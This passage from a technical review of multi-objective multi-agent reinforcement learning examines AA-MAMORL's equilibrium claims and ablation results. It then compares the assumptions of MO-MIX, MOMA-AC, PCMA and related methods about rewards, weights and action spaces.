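The paper aims for a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's policy specifies an action for every set of weights the agent might have, and no agent can expect to gain by changing its policy, given its beliefs about the others' weights. Suppose each of the two commuters knows their own weight on cost and believes that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If Y takes the taxi whenever Y's weight is below c, then from X's point of view Y takes it with probability c. X's best reply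 is to take the taxi if X's own weight is below 4/(7 − 2c). In equilibrium, both use the same threshold, so c = 4/(7 − 2c), which gives c ≈ 0.72. A commuter with a weight of 0.7 therefore takes the taxi, but would do better to take the train if the other's weight were known to be 0.9.

This example conflicts with the paper's first theorem, that Bayesian Nash equilibrium is inapplicable when agents know only that the others' weights are uniformly distributed. Under the standard definition, such a distribution is the kind of belief an equilibrium needs, and the commuters have one. The other two theorems are less surprising. An equilibrium exists if agents can observe each other's weights before acting, and also if each agent's weights are a continuous function of its own observation, under the usual technical conditions.

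The paper's main method, AA-MAMORL, relies on the last case. For example, a traveller in a hurry cares more about time, so someone who knows the traveller's situation can work out the weights. During training, a central critic receives every agent's observation, action and weights, and predicts a separate return vector for each agent. It uses attention, a technique that learns how much each agent's information should influence the prediction for another. Each agent then updates its policy to increase its own weighted return. After training, the agents act only on their own observations and do not communicate.

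The tests cover nine tasks, including the walkers and drone tasks described earlier. AA-MAMORL has the highest average weighted return on all nine and the largest hypervolume on six. Two other versions show which parts matter. In one, every agent sees everybody's weights, even while acting. In the other, each agent learns from its own observations and weights alone. The average weighted returns on three of the tasks are:

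| | AA-MAMORL | Everyone's weights visible | Own weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Walkers** | −25.8 | −31.4 | −102.4 |
| **Catch** | 528.1 | 255.9 | 161.0 |
| **Spread** | −53.8 | −128.3 | −130.7 |

The paper takes the poor results in the last column as support for its first theorem, but they show only that these learners failed to find an equilibrium, and one may still exist. The results in the middle column are harder to reconcile with the claim that access to all the weights is what matters. Those agents have more information while acting than AA-MAMORL's agents, yet they do worse on all nine tasks. AA-MAMORL's attention critic probably explains much of the difference. Testing a version with attention but without the other agents' weights would help to check this, though the critic could still partly infer the weights from the observations.

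None of the measures shows how close the agents are to equilibrium. The average weighted return measures welfare, and the paper does not report how much an agent could gain by switching to another policy. This is a particular problem in games with opposing sides, such as Tag, where one side chases the other. The average over both sides can rise because one of them plays badly.

### Continuous actions, and what the methods assume

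MO-MIX works only with discrete actions, which seriously limits its use for robots. A robot with four joints and five settings per joint has 5⁴ = 625 actions, and finer control makes the number much larger. In Reference, Xia and Herrmann had to reduce ten message channels with adjustable contents to 11 choices so that MO-MIX could run.

Callaghan and colleagues avoid this with MOMA-AC, the single network described earlier that covers all weights. They built it on DDPG and its successor TD3, two algorithms for continuous control. In both, a policy network outputs an action directly, and the critic provides the direction in which a small change to the action would raise the predicted return, so no agent has to compare all its actions. MOMA-AC combines a central critic with a policy network that has several output heads.

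The methods assume different things about the game:

| Method | Rewards | Weights | Actions | One training covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MO-MIX** | team | the team's, chosen afterwards | discrete | all weights |
| **MOMA-AC** | team | the team's, chosen afterwards | continuous | all weights |
| **MO-COMA and MIRL** | team | the team's, fixed in advance | either | one set of weights |
| **PCMA** | individual, plus a team goal | learned as a training aid | either | one team goal |
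| **AA-MAMORL** | individual | private, set by observations | either | all weights the observations produce |

For a MODec-POMDP whose user may change their preferences, MO-MIX and MOMA-AC are the natural candidates. MIRL and MOMAPPO must be retrained for every set of team weights. All of these methods also work in principle for MOMMDPs. *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* describes MO-MIX as a method for individual rewards, but Hu and colleagues define the reward as a team reward, so MO-MIX's weak results in that comparison are not surprising.

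Every method in the table uses weighted sums. None is designed for a user who wants to maximise the lowest colour score in Ingenious, or to distinguish between judging single runs and judging averages over runs.

### Individual rewards with unknown utilities

Far fewer methods are available for a MOSG in which nobody knows the players' utilities during training. AA-MAMORL can run on a MOSG, but it needs a rule that produces each agent's weights. PCMA needs a team goal, which opponents do not have. Lin and colleagues' method covers unknown weights but is impractical for large games.

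The version of AA-MAMORL in which all agents' weights are visible comes closest. In its general form, it trains on randomly drawn weights for all agents and takes all these weights as input, so a researcher could enter any combination after training and see how the agents behave. However, it would return at most one equilibrium per combination, and the published experiments do not test this use because they make the weights a fixed function of the observations.

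These papers test their methods on moving dots, drones, walkers, robot joints, cars and StarCraft units, but not on MOMAland's board games. When preferences are unknown in MO-Connect4 or MO-Breakthrough, a researcher still has to train the players separately for each of many randomly drawn sets of weights.
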